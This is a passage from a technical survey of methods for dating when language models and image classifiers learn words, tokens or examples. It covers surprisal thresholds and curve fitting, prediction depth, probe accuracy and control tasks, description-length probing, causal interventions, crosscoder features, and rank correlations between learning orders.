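where κ is the slope. At *p* = 0.9 the left side is 9, so with a slope of 1 a model needs nine times as much data to get 90% of the way as to get halfway. With a slope of 2 it needs only three times as much. Suppose a model gets halfway on one word at step 1,000 with a slope of 1, and halfway on another at step 2,000 with a slope of 2. It gets 90% of the way at steps 9,000 and 6,000, so the order reverses. The tidy result for exponential curves, where the fraction made no difference, does not hold for sigmoids with different slopes.

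In GPT-2 models that Frank trained on 24 million words of speech to and by children, the slopes for individual words clustered around 1. If the slopes were all exactly equal, changing the cut-off would multiply every word's learning time by the same factor, and the order of the words would stay the same. Frank's estimates for five groups of children were much steeper, between 10.6 and 13.3. At those slopes, a child's chance of producing a word rises from 50% to 90% as the child's age increases by about a fifth, for example from 20 to 24 months. The exact cut-off therefore matters much less in research on children's word learning, where the 50% rule comes from, than for language models.

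A learning curve built from checkpoints also mixes the effects of new data with those of repeated passes over old data. To check whether this affected the slopes, Frank trained another 180 models on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words to 24 million, and built the curves from the finished models. The slopes again showed no sign of the acceleration seen in children.

How well a finished model predicts a word is no substitute for using checkpoints to measure when it learned the word. Chang and Bergen found correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between the lowest surprisal a model reached on a word and the word's age of acquisition. But this was mostly because frequent words reach lower surprisal and are learned earlier. After they adjusted for frequency, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

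### Single tokens and flexible curves

Averaging over 512 occurrences gives a smooth curve but hides differences between contexts. A word's average loss can be halfway down because the model has half-learned the word everywhere, or because it predicts the word well in some phrases and hardly at all in others. Chang and colleagues therefore estimated when the models learned each individual occurrence. They used the five runs mentioned earlier, each of which trained a 124-million-parameter model for a million steps. They measured loss on the same million held-out tokens, ten from each of 100,000 sequences.

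The curve for a single token in its context often has several peaks and dips, which a sigmoid cannot follow. Chang and colleagues instead used a generalized additive model, here 25 connected line segments with some smoothing. They set the cut-off halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest point of the fitted curve. Because the curve can cross the cut-off several times, they took the first crossing.

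They also computed other summaries of each curve and checked how well each one agreed between runs.

| Summary of a token's curve | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Final surprisal (average over the last quarter of training) | 0.98 |
| Age of acquisition | 0.84 |
| Forgettability (the sum of all rises in the fitted curve) | 0.79 |
| Variability (standard deviation over the last quarter of training) | 0.65 |

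A correlation of 0.84 means that tokens learned early in one run are usually learned early in another. That correlation is high for a measurement on one token in one context, though some of it comes from token frequency, which is the same across runs. How well a token is finally predicted is even more consistent across runs than when it is learned.

Final surprisal and age of acquisition are only weakly correlated here (0.31), whereas Chang and Bergen found correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 for whole words. This is probably because contexts differ so much. A common word in an unusual context can still have high surprisal at the end of training, even though the model made most of its small improvement on it early.

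The halfway rule can assign an early age of acquisition to tokens that a model never learns. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were among the 1% with the earliest ages of acquisition and also among the 1% that were least likely given the four tokens before them. For 96% of these, the model never did more than 5% better than a random guess. If a random guess has a surprisal of 15.6 bits, a 5% improvement is about 0.8 bits, so the halfway cut-off is only 0.4 bits below the starting surprisal. A model can pass it just by learning which tokens are common. For most of the 122 tokens, surprisal reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps, then rose substantially and fluctuated for the rest of training.

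These tokens are extreme cases, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But they come at the very start of the learning order, where a reader would expect to find the easiest tokens. An analysis could avoid this by giving no date to any token whose best surprisal is close to that of a random guess, though more tokens would then lack dates.

The problem could be worse when comparing models of different sizes. All five of these models were small, and earlier work found that larger models eventually learn some examples that smaller ones never do. The small model may appear to learn such an example first, because its learning date reflects a trivial improvement while the large model's later date reflects a real one.

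### Curves that rise again

Fitting a curve can change the measured learning time by smoothing out fluctuations in surprisal. Suppose a token's surprisal at checkpoints 0 to 7 is 15, 12, 6, 6, 14, 14, 6, 4, and a random guess has a surprisal of 15. The raw values first fall below the halfway cut-off of 9.5 at checkpoint 2, but they rise above it at checkpoint 4 and stay below it only from checkpoint 6.

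A sigmoid that starts high and ends low never rises. The non-rising curve closest to these eight values by squared error is 15, 12, 10, 10, 10, 10, 6, 4. It replaces the dip and rebound with a plateau at 10, just above the cut-off, and so gives a learning time of 6, whereas a curve flexible enough to follow the dip gives 2. First correct prediction and stable correctness disagree in the same way, but here the choice of curve determines which answer the researcher gets, perhaps without their noticing.

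Chang and colleagues identified 269 tokens that were among both the 5% most forgettable and the 5% with the lowest final surprisal. For 92% of them, the fitted surprisal curve rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and later came back down. If the curve had already crossed the cut-off before the rise, using the first crossing as the learning date leaves out the relapse. A rise does not necessarily mean that the model got worse overall, however. The model may have moved probability to other tokens that fit the context better on average, even though the text continued differently.

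Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) argue in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* that thresholds suit only curves that mostly move in one direction. They smoothed their curves with a moving average, which assumes no particular shape, and counted a word as learned once its curve stopped changing, at the earliest checkpoint from which no two values differ by a tolerance ε or more. On a curve that only falls, this is equivalent to a threshold set ε above the item's own final loss. With ε = 0.5 and a long run, the learning time is 2.71 for item A in the earlier example and 5.99 for item B.

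This rule is closer to stable correctness and has similar weaknesses. It gives no date to a word whose curve keeps fluctuating by more than ε. When ε was small, as many as half the words had no date in models trained on the smallest dataset. Ficarra and colleagues chose ε = 0.07 and left out any word that failed to settle in even one of three runs, which removes the least stable words. The rule also doesn't test whether the final value is good, so a model that settles on a poor prediction counts as having learned the word.

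### Double sigmoids and neural age of acquisition

Many word curves fall in two stages. Surprisal first moves to a plateau that matches the word's overall frequency, then falls again once the model starts to use context. A single sigmoid has only one drop, so it either blurs the two stages together or fits one of them badly. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, therefore fitted a double sigmoid, the sum of two S-shaped curves, which can level off in between. The plateaus in their fits closely matched surprisals calculated from word frequency alone. A double sigmoid was enough for their runs of 10,000 steps, but they note that much longer runs may need more flexible curves.

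When the loss plateaus near the cut-off, a small difference in the plateau's height can change the learning time a lot. A plateau slightly above the cut-off, rather than slightly below it, moves the learning time from the first stage to the second, which may come thousands of steps later. Partly for this reason, it helps to look at more than one cut-off. Ma and colleagues report what they call neural age of acquisition both at the halfway point and as an average over ten cut-offs from 50% to 95% of the way down.

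The two versions can give different answers about which model learns faster. Ma and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that sometimes switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model was rewarded for text that seemed advanced for its stage of training. The model learned from a teacher model's demonstrations in one setup, and from both demonstrations and its own attempts in another. The table gives the results, converted from logarithms to steps, for words from the children's checklist in models trained on books.

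| Training | Halfway | Average over ten cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1,820 |
| Demonstrations | 457 | 933 |
| Demonstrations and attempts | 288 | 1,288 |

Adding the model's own attempts helps it reach the halfway point sooner but makes it slower over the whole range of cut-offs. Both differences are several times larger than their standard errors. This reversal is an exception, because the model with both kinds of feedback came first on both measures in the other three combinations of training text and word list. Ma and colleagues also note that an early date shows only speed, since a model can improve quickly on a word and still predict it poorly at the end.

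Age of acquisition has since become a common tool. BabyLM is a challenge to train models on about as much text as a child encounters. Its standard tests correlate surprisal with words' ages of acquisition, as *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the neural version to test whether a model learns verbs faster if it also learns to predict images. They trained a model to describe an action from pictures of before and after it. In some runs, they also trained it to predict the "after" picture from the "before" picture, or the reverse.

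When trained only on descriptions, the model got halfway on verbs at about step 500. With the fastest mix, in which half the training was on predicting the "before" picture, it got there at about step 340. A mix that divided the picture practice equally between the two directions took until about step 360 but had the lowest final surprisal on verbs. It reached 8.05 bits on unfamiliar combinations of verb and noun, compared with 8.15 for the fastest mix. Both mixes clearly beat training on descriptions alone, but it is hard to be sure which of the two was faster, because the gap is small and each halfway step comes from one curve fitted to three pooled runs.

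Ma, Ding and colleagues set the cut-off halfway between the highest and lowest surprisal they observed for a word, rather than halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest value. This changes when a word counts as learned if its surprisal rises before it falls. For example, if a random guess has a surprisal of 15 bits and a rare word's surprisal climbs to 18 before falling to 5, the cut-off is 11.5 bits rather than 10, and the model reaches it sooner.

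One pair of results seems to show the problem with relative thresholds described earlier. When the model trained equally on descriptions and the two kinds of picture prediction, it ended up worse at verbs in unfamiliar combinations than in familiar ones (8.61 bits compared with 8.28). Yet it made half of its total improvement on the unfamiliar ones earlier, at about step 430 rather than 590. A model can reach the halfway point sooner when it has less improvement to make. The two test sets also contain different verbs, so this may not be the whole explanation.

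Curve fitting can fail. When Ma, Ding and colleagues compared kinds of verbs, they had final surprisals for 88 verbs but ages of acquisition for only 82, because they could not fit a usable curve to the other six. Those six are probably not a random sample, since irregular curves are the hardest to fit.

### Predicting a word where it does not belong

All of these learning times, except some of Ficarra and colleagues', are based on surprisal at places where the word occurs. A model could do well there by giving the word a high probability everywhere, so Ficarra and colleagues also measured the probability a model gives a word in contexts where something else comes next. Some of their nine measures compared the small model with a much larger one. Most pairs of measures gave learning times that were weakly or negatively correlated.

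Two measures of when a word is learned can disagree widely. Ficarra and colleagues compared the learning times of eight words in one run. The word "the" was learned first when they measured surprisal where the words occur, but last when they measured it where the words do not occur, although the eight times were close together on the second measure. Perhaps the model soon learned that "the" is common but took much longer to learn how unlikely it is in each place where it does not belong.

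*Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) objects to surprisal for a different reason. A word like "dog" can be expected in one context and surprising in another, whether or not the model knows that it is a word. The alternative is to test whether the model can tell real words from made-up ones. This test measures when a model learns that a word exists, while surprisal measures when it learns to predict the word in running text. A model could reach these two points at very different times, and the two measures need not put words in the same order.

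## Prediction depth and probe accuracy

The learning times described so far all come from a network's output. Researchers can also look inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to its internal activations. Two common measures use probes. Prediction depth shows how early in its layers a trained network settles on its answer to an example. Probe accuracy, measured at successive checkpoints, shows when a piece of information becomes readable inside the network. Neither measure shows when the network starts to answer correctly, and both can be far from that time.

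### How a probe works

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. A language model has one such list for every token at every layer. To find out whether the activations carry information about, say, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the network on sentences with known labels ("singular" or "plural") and save the activations at one layer.
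2. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations, without changing the network.
3. Test the classifier on new sentences.

The most common choice is a linear probe. For two labels it computes

P(plural) = 1/(1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

where *h* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are the fitted weights. The product *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network, so as a probe it can find patterns that no weighted sum captures. A nearest-neighbor probe needs no fitting. It looks up the labeled examples with the most similar activations and takes their most common label.

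### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues compute prediction depth for an image in a fully trained classifier as follows:

1. Save the activations of all training images at the input, after chosen layers, and after the softmax, the last step, which turns the network's scores into probabilities.
2. At each of these places, find the 30 training images whose activations are closest to those of the image in question. Their most common label is the probe's answer.
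3. Compare every probe's answer with the class that the whole network finally predicts.
4. Take the earliest place from which that probe and all later ones agree with the final prediction. If every probe agrees, including the one at the input, the depth is 0.

Suppose a network with six layers classifies a photograph as a dog, and the 30 neighbors at each place have these labels:

| Probe after | Dog | Cat | Frog | Probe's answer |
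|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0) | 8 | 7 | 15 | frog |
| Layer 1 | 13 | 11 | 6 | dog |
| Layer 2 | 11 | 15 | 4 | cat |
| Layer 3 | 17 | 11 | 2 | dog |
| Layer 4 | 24 | 6 | 0 | dog |
| Layer 5 | 29 | 1 | 0 | dog |
| Layer 6 (softmax) | 30 | 0 | 0 | dog |

The prediction depth is 3. The probe after layer 1 also predicts "dog", but it doesn't count because the next one predicts "cat". The rule works like stable correctness, with layers in place of checkpoints, and it has the same weakness. If three of the cats at layer 2 had been dogs, "dog" would have won there by 14 to 12, and the depth would have been 1.

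Baldock and colleagues found that the probes in one network had nearly the same accuracy with 3, 10 or 30 neighbors. This is average accuracy, however, and the prediction depth of a single image can still change if a few neighbors' votes change.

Prediction depth is also a coarse measure. In VGG16, a standard image classifier, the probes sit after each of 13 layers and the softmax, so depth can take only 15 values. Most of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 must therefore tie.

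### Why nearest neighbors and the predicted class

Baldock and colleagues considered other definitions. One would compare the probes with the true class instead of the predicted one, but that definition needs a separate rule for wrong answers.

Prediction depth could also have been measured with logistic regression, a linear probe. But in VGG16, logistic regression could completely separate the classes of the training images after the first layer, so nearly every training image would have had the same very low depth. Nearest-neighbor accuracy rises more gradually and peaks only once images of the same class have gathered together. Prediction depth therefore shows where the information needed for an answer has become so prominent that images of one class lie close to each other, rather than where that information first exists.

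A third approach would be to train networks with different numbers of layers and find the shallowest one that classifies the image correctly. This takes a lot of compute, and adding layers can change which of two images is harder.

### Depth and learning time

The main experiments used four image datasets and three network architectures: VGG16, ResNet18 and an MLP with seven hidden layers. For each pairing of dataset and architecture, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 models, each time holding out a random 10% of the images for validation. Each image was therefore held out from about 25 models and used to train about 225. They averaged its prediction depth separately over the two groups.

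Prediction depths were highly consistent between seeds and between kinds of network. ResNet18 and VGG16 agreed more closely with each other than VGG16 did with the MLP, probably because the first two both scan images with small filters. The average depth also rose with the apparent difficulty of the dataset, from Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) through house numbers and CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

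Prediction depth correlated positively with iteration learned, the training step at which a network settles on its final answer for an image. On average, images whose predictions settle in earlier layers also settle earlier in training. This held for all four datasets and all three kinds of network, in both training and validation.

This result has two limitations. First, it compares averages over many models, so it is stronger evidence about which images are easy in general than about whether an image's depth in one run predicts its learning time in that run. Second, both measures use the network's final answer as their target. If a network gives an image an odd final answer, predictions from early layers and early checkpoints are both likely to differ from it, so the image gets a high depth and a late learning time for the same reason.

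The random-label experiment described earlier provides stronger evidence. During training, the network put mislabeled images in their original classes before it learned the assigned ones. Probes of the trained network show the same order across layers, grouping a mislabeled image with its original class in early layers and with its assigned class only in later ones.

An image's prediction depth also depends on how the network was trained. In a smaller experiment with 4,096 pictures of horses and deer, Baldock and colleagues trained a network using very small updates, each computed from all the images at once, and a loss that gives no further training signal once an answer is right. This network separated the two classes only in its last layers, so depths were high. A network trained in the ordinary way on the same pictures separated them in much earlier layers and was more accurate, at 87.6%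 compared with 69.5%.

### Four kinds of difficulty

The same image can have a low depth when the network trains on it and a high one when it doesn't, or the reverse. Baldock and colleagues use the two depths to distinguish four extreme cases, shown here with pictures of birds from CIFAR-10:

| Depth in validation | Depth in training | Kind of image | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
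| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue background, which resemble airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Networks usually get the easy images right. They nearly always misclassify images that look like a different class, but they settle on the wrong answer early, in run after run. Mislabeled images belong to this group.

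For images that are ambiguous without their label, probes in the middle layers can be more accurate than the whole network. Among the 100 most extreme cases in ResNet18, the network classified about 25% correctly, while the nearest-neighbor probe at layer 4 classified about 98% correctly. Much of this gain probably comes from how the images were chosen. A low depth in training means that an image's neighbors already share its label in the early layers, so a probe there was bound to do well.

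### Low depth, wrong answer or late learning

A low depth therefore does not guarantee that an answer is right. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) describe a photograph of a truck without its cabin, which a VGG16 network with 89.9% accuracy classified as a ship at a very low depth. Ranking by depth would place this photograph among the easiest images in the test set. Meng and colleagues also found images that people struggled to identify but that the network classified correctly from early layers on, because the training set contained very similar pictures.

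An example can also have a low prediction depth but be learned late. The probe at the input compares raw pixels, so training the network doesn't change the probe's predictions. For most Fashion MNIST images, this probe and all the later ones agree with the trained network, which gives a depth of 0. But an untrained network can only guess among the ten classes, and some networks use only a few of the labels early in training. If a network didn't predict "sandal" for any image until step 2,000, a typical sandal could have a depth of 0 and a learning time of 2,000. Depth also can't order the many images at depth 0, although the network may have learned them at quite different times.

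### Dating information with probes

To find when information becomes readable, researchers test probes at many checkpoints and note when accuracy passes a threshold. They usually fit a new probe at each checkpoint, because a network can keep the same information but change how it represents it. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that most of the internal features they tracked in a small Pythia model changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. A linear probe fitted before that point would probably fail after it, even if the model had lost no information.

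An early large study of this kind is *Probing Across Time* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021). They trained their own copy of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model that fills in missing words, for a million steps on 205 GB of text. They saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps and more frequently at the start, and ran five sets of tests on each.

| What the tests measured | Method | Result |
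|---|---|---|
| Linguistic labels, such as parts of speech | Linear probes | 97% of the improvement within 20% of training |
| Grammar | The model scores a correct and an incorrect sentence | 97% level at 36% of training |
| Facts and some common sense | The model fills in a blank | Mostly more than half of training |
| Common sense | The model scores sensible and senseless sentences | Mostly more than half of training, with large fluctuations |
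| Reasoning | The model picks from two to five words | Many abilities never learned |

Liu, Wang and colleagues found the same broad order when they trained models on encyclopedia articles, news or stories alone, and when they varied the amount of text from 4 to 36 GB.

Only the first set of tests trains linear probes. The others use the model's own predictions, so part of the difference between language and facts could come from the method. A probe learns from labeled examples, while to get a fact right, the model has to rank the correct word above every other word in its vocabulary. The grammar tests partly address this concern, since they use no trained classifier and most of them also showed fast learning. But choosing between two sentences is much easier than finding one word among tens of thousands.

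The study defined learning time as the number of training steps a model took to reach a fraction of its own best score. On one reasoning test, about whether things are always or never true, RoBERTa scored best before any training and mostly got worse afterward, so this rule counts it as having learned the task at step 0.

### How the choice of probe moves the date

A probe date depends on the probe as well as the network. Suppose three probes for the same two-way label have these accuracies, in percent:

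| Probe | Step 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,000 examples | 52 | 58 | 68 | 79 | 88 |
| Linear, 10,000 examples | 55 | 66 | 78 | 86 | 91 |
| MLP, 10,000 examples | 74 | 82 | 89 | 93 | 95 |

With a cut-off of 85%, the information becomes readable at step 8,000, 4,000 or 2,000, depending on the probe. With a cut-off of 75%, these steps fall to 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000. At 70%, the information is already readable with the MLP probe at step 0, before the network has learned anything.

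More data helps a probe detect weaker patterns, and a more powerful probe can also learn part of the task itself. Activations in an untrained network still contain much of the input in scrambled form, so a strong classifier with enough examples can learn the task from them almost as if it were trained on the text directly. In a pilot study, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that MLP probes scored far higher than linear ones even on an untrained RoBERTa, in some cases close to their highest score at any point in training. They chose linear probes because they could not use the MLP probes to track the model's learning.

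A stronger probe can change the order of the dates, since there's no reason to expect it to move them all by the same amount. With an MLP probe, a label that depends mostly on which word is present may become readable at step 0, while the date for a label that depends on the whole sentence may move only a little.

Linear probes can also give misleading learning dates. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested how well probes could read two properties of geometric constraints from eight language models. For one property, probes scored 0.718 to 0.739 on pretrained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on models with random weights. Any cut-off below 0.676 would therefore count this property as learned before training began. For the other property, pretraining raised scores by 0.174 to 0.220, so a learning date would be much more meaningful.

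Measuring improvement from step 0 avoids the worst of this problem. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *Learning to Read Out*, where they probed the output weights of a Pythia model for 35 categories of words, such as animals. They counted a category as readable once the probe's accuracy had stayed at or above 55%, and at least 5 percentage points above its starting value, for three checkpoints in a row. All 35 categories met this standard by step 1,000. The threshold is low, since guessing gives 50% and the median category's final accuracy was 87%, but 33 of the categories also made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000.

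### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be labeled a verb and "run" a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

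They tested probes for 45 parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the large MLP is nearly as good at memorizing random ones. The MLP's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Fitting the probe on fewer examples also raised selectivity on this task, but dropout, the usual method of restraining a probe, mostly didn't.

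Ranking layers by selectivity can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2 compared with 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 compared with 26.0) because words were harder to identify from its activations. The same could happen between checkpoints. If exact words become harder to identify as training continues, selectivity will rise even when part-of-speech tagging gets no easier. A cut-off on selectivity could then mark a point in training when the network learned nothing new about parts of speech.

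A control task also rules out only the shortcut it is designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations from a given point in a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

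*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which gets labels by prompting the language model, reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. That result would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A pretrained model may be good at learning new associations, in which case accuracy on a control task partly measures the model rather than the probe.

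### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version, the sender transmits them in blocks. After each block, both people fit the same probe to everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the probe gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is its surprisal.

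Suppose 1,000 labels have two equally common values and are sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits, because there is no probe yet. At a late checkpoint, a probe fitted to 100 examples gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, so each remaining label takes about 0.15 bits. The total is about 100 + 61 + 76 = 237 bits. At an earlier checkpoint, the probe is still at chance after 100 examples and needs 500 to reach 0.9, so the total is about 100 + 400 + 76 = 576 bits. A probe fitted to 500 examples would be equally accurate at both checkpoints, but the code is shorter at the later one because the information is much easier to extract.

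Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech test with a large MLP probe on ELMo. Layer 0 represents each word without its context:

| Activations | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels take far more bits to encode. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten. Code length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech test, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy on a trained ELMo and 95.7% on one with random weights above layer 0, but the labels took about 50% more bits to encode with the partly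 random model.

The method is still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). It makes the choice of probe less important for dating when something was learned, but researchers still have to choose a cut-off for how many bits count as learned.

### When the probe succeeds and the model fails

In recent studies, probes often succeed long before the model does. One study gave Pythia models prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the scores of "are" and "is". In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a linear probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, while the model's own choices were still at chance. A probe given only the words of the prompt also stayed near chance, so the first probe was not just recognizing particular nouns.

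Part of the delay comes from the last step of the model. A language model computes the score of each token *v* as

score(*v*) = *h* · *w*ᵥ

where *h* is the final list of activations and *w*ᵥ is that token's row in a table of weights, the readout. The readout starts out random, like everything else. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δ*h* · *w*ᵥ + *h* · Δ*w*ᵥ + Δ*h* · Δ*w*ᵥ

so the model can start to prefer "are" because its activations improved, because the readout did, or both. He and colleagues tested this by combining the activations of one checkpoint with the readout of another. In Pythia-1B, the readout from step 1,000 predicted the next token from step-256 activations better than their own readout did, lowering the loss by about 2.2 bits. Swapping didn't explain everything, however. At step 512 in the larger model, no readout from any intermediate checkpoint could choose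 between "are" and "is", although the probe could.

He and colleagues also trained small models that differed in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned at a quarter of the normal rate, the model's output caught up with a probe by step 2,048 instead of 1,024, but the final loss was almost the same. A setting that hardly affects what the model finally learns can therefore shift a date based on behavior, though this evidence comes from one run per setting at a single small size.

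Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence had been altered.

| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | not reported |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
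| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is 11.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since each probe learned from 288 labeled trials and the model was given none. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the model may also have been unable to interpret the question. The result also depends on the layer where the disturbance occurs. When Rubin and colleagues moved it from the first layer to a slightly later one, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

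### Does the model use what the probe finds?

These results support the long-standing objection that probes can detect information a network never uses. The clearest case is the untrained OLMo, where a probe does far better than chance even though a network with random weights isn't using any information to answer questions. The point in training when a probe can first read some information may therefore have little to do with learning.

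Researchers respond with causal tests, in which they change the activations along the direction that a probe has found and check whether the output changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, did this at several Pythia checkpoints. Each prompt assigned tasks to six names, added some distracting words, and then asked for one name's task. When the model answered wrongly, they pushed its activations away from the answer it gave and toward another one, then ran the remaining layers. These are the numbers of errors they repaired in Pythia-1.4B:

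| Step | Errors | Push toward the correct answer | Push toward the probe's answer | Push in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 1,000, nothing helps. By step 8,000, pushing toward the correct answer fixes 80% of errors, so the later layers clearly respond to these directions. Pushing toward the probe's answer fixes only 19%, probably because the probe is often wrong. It also makes some correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy falls slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the end of training, the same method raises overall accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

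This answers part of the objection. By late in training, the probe's directions affect the rest of the network, which a useless by-product would not do. But the test shows only that the model responds when someone changes its activations along those directions. Without that intervention, the model may compute its answers in another way.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also point out that information isn't necessarily lost before the output when a probe is correct but the model's answer is wrong. For example, a model could always give the first of two answers a score of 0, and give the second a score of −1 when the second is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model would always pick the first answer, but it would give the second a probability of 0.27 when the second is right and 0.12 when it is wrong, so the output would still contain the information. Accuracy doesn't reflect this information, but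 surprisal would reflect some of it. Some gaps between probes and behavior may therefore come from measuring behavior by accuracy.

They looked for this in Pythia-1.4B by trying to predict the correct task from either the final activations or the model's scores for the possible tasks. They found no clear difference between the two on the errors at the last checkpoint. The test was weak because both predictions were about as accurate as guessing among the six tasks in the prompt.

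### Tracking features without choosing labels

A probe can show when a network learned a piece of information only if a researcher thought to label it. Ge and colleagues instead used a crosscoder, which finds recurring patterns in the activations, called features, and matches them across checkpoints. It reconstructs the activations at every checkpoint as a sum of a few features. Each feature has its own direction and strength at each checkpoint, so its strength over time serves as a learning curve. To check this, Ge and colleagues fitted linear probes to detect when features were active. The stronger a feature was at a checkpoint, the smaller the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87.

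Researchers applied the method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed from the start and faded, but most began to form around step 1,000. The loss had already fallen a long way by then, mainly because the models had learned how common single words and pairs of words were. Features that another language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

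Ge and colleagues also ran causal tests. On tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are", removing a few tens of features disrupted performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only those features was enough to recover it. This is better evidence that the network uses the features than a probe's accuracy would be, although the tasks were simple.

A feature can appear much later in training than the behavior it supports. In Pythia-6.9B, most features that detect a repeated pattern appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or about 21 to 210 billion tokens. The induction heads that continue such patterns form before about 3 billion tokens, according to earlier work that Aoyama and colleagues cite. Both dates could be right, since a model might start copying with a general mechanism and develop features for particular kinds of repetition much later.

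Features can also keep changing after behavior stops improving. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and ranked features by their effect on the model's answers. Early on, important features detected particular word endings, such as "-ists" in "capitalists". Later ones responded to grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had leveled off.

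## Measuring whether two learning orders agree

Once every item has a learning time, researchers can rank the items by learning time in each of two models and compare the rankings, usually with Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. Both rank correlations run from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for unrelated orders. But a high value can be misleading. Two models can have a rho of 0.86 only because the same items remained unlearned in both.

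### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Suppose two models learn five items at these steps:

| Item | Model 1 | Model 2 | Rank in model 1 | Rank in model 2 | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 100 | 400 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| W | 200 | 700 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| X | 500 | 300 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 900 | 1,500 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rho uses the difference between each item's two ranks. For *n* items without ties,

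ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Kendall's tau uses pairs of items. A pair is concordant if both models learn the same item of the two first, and discordant if they learn the two in opposite orders. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

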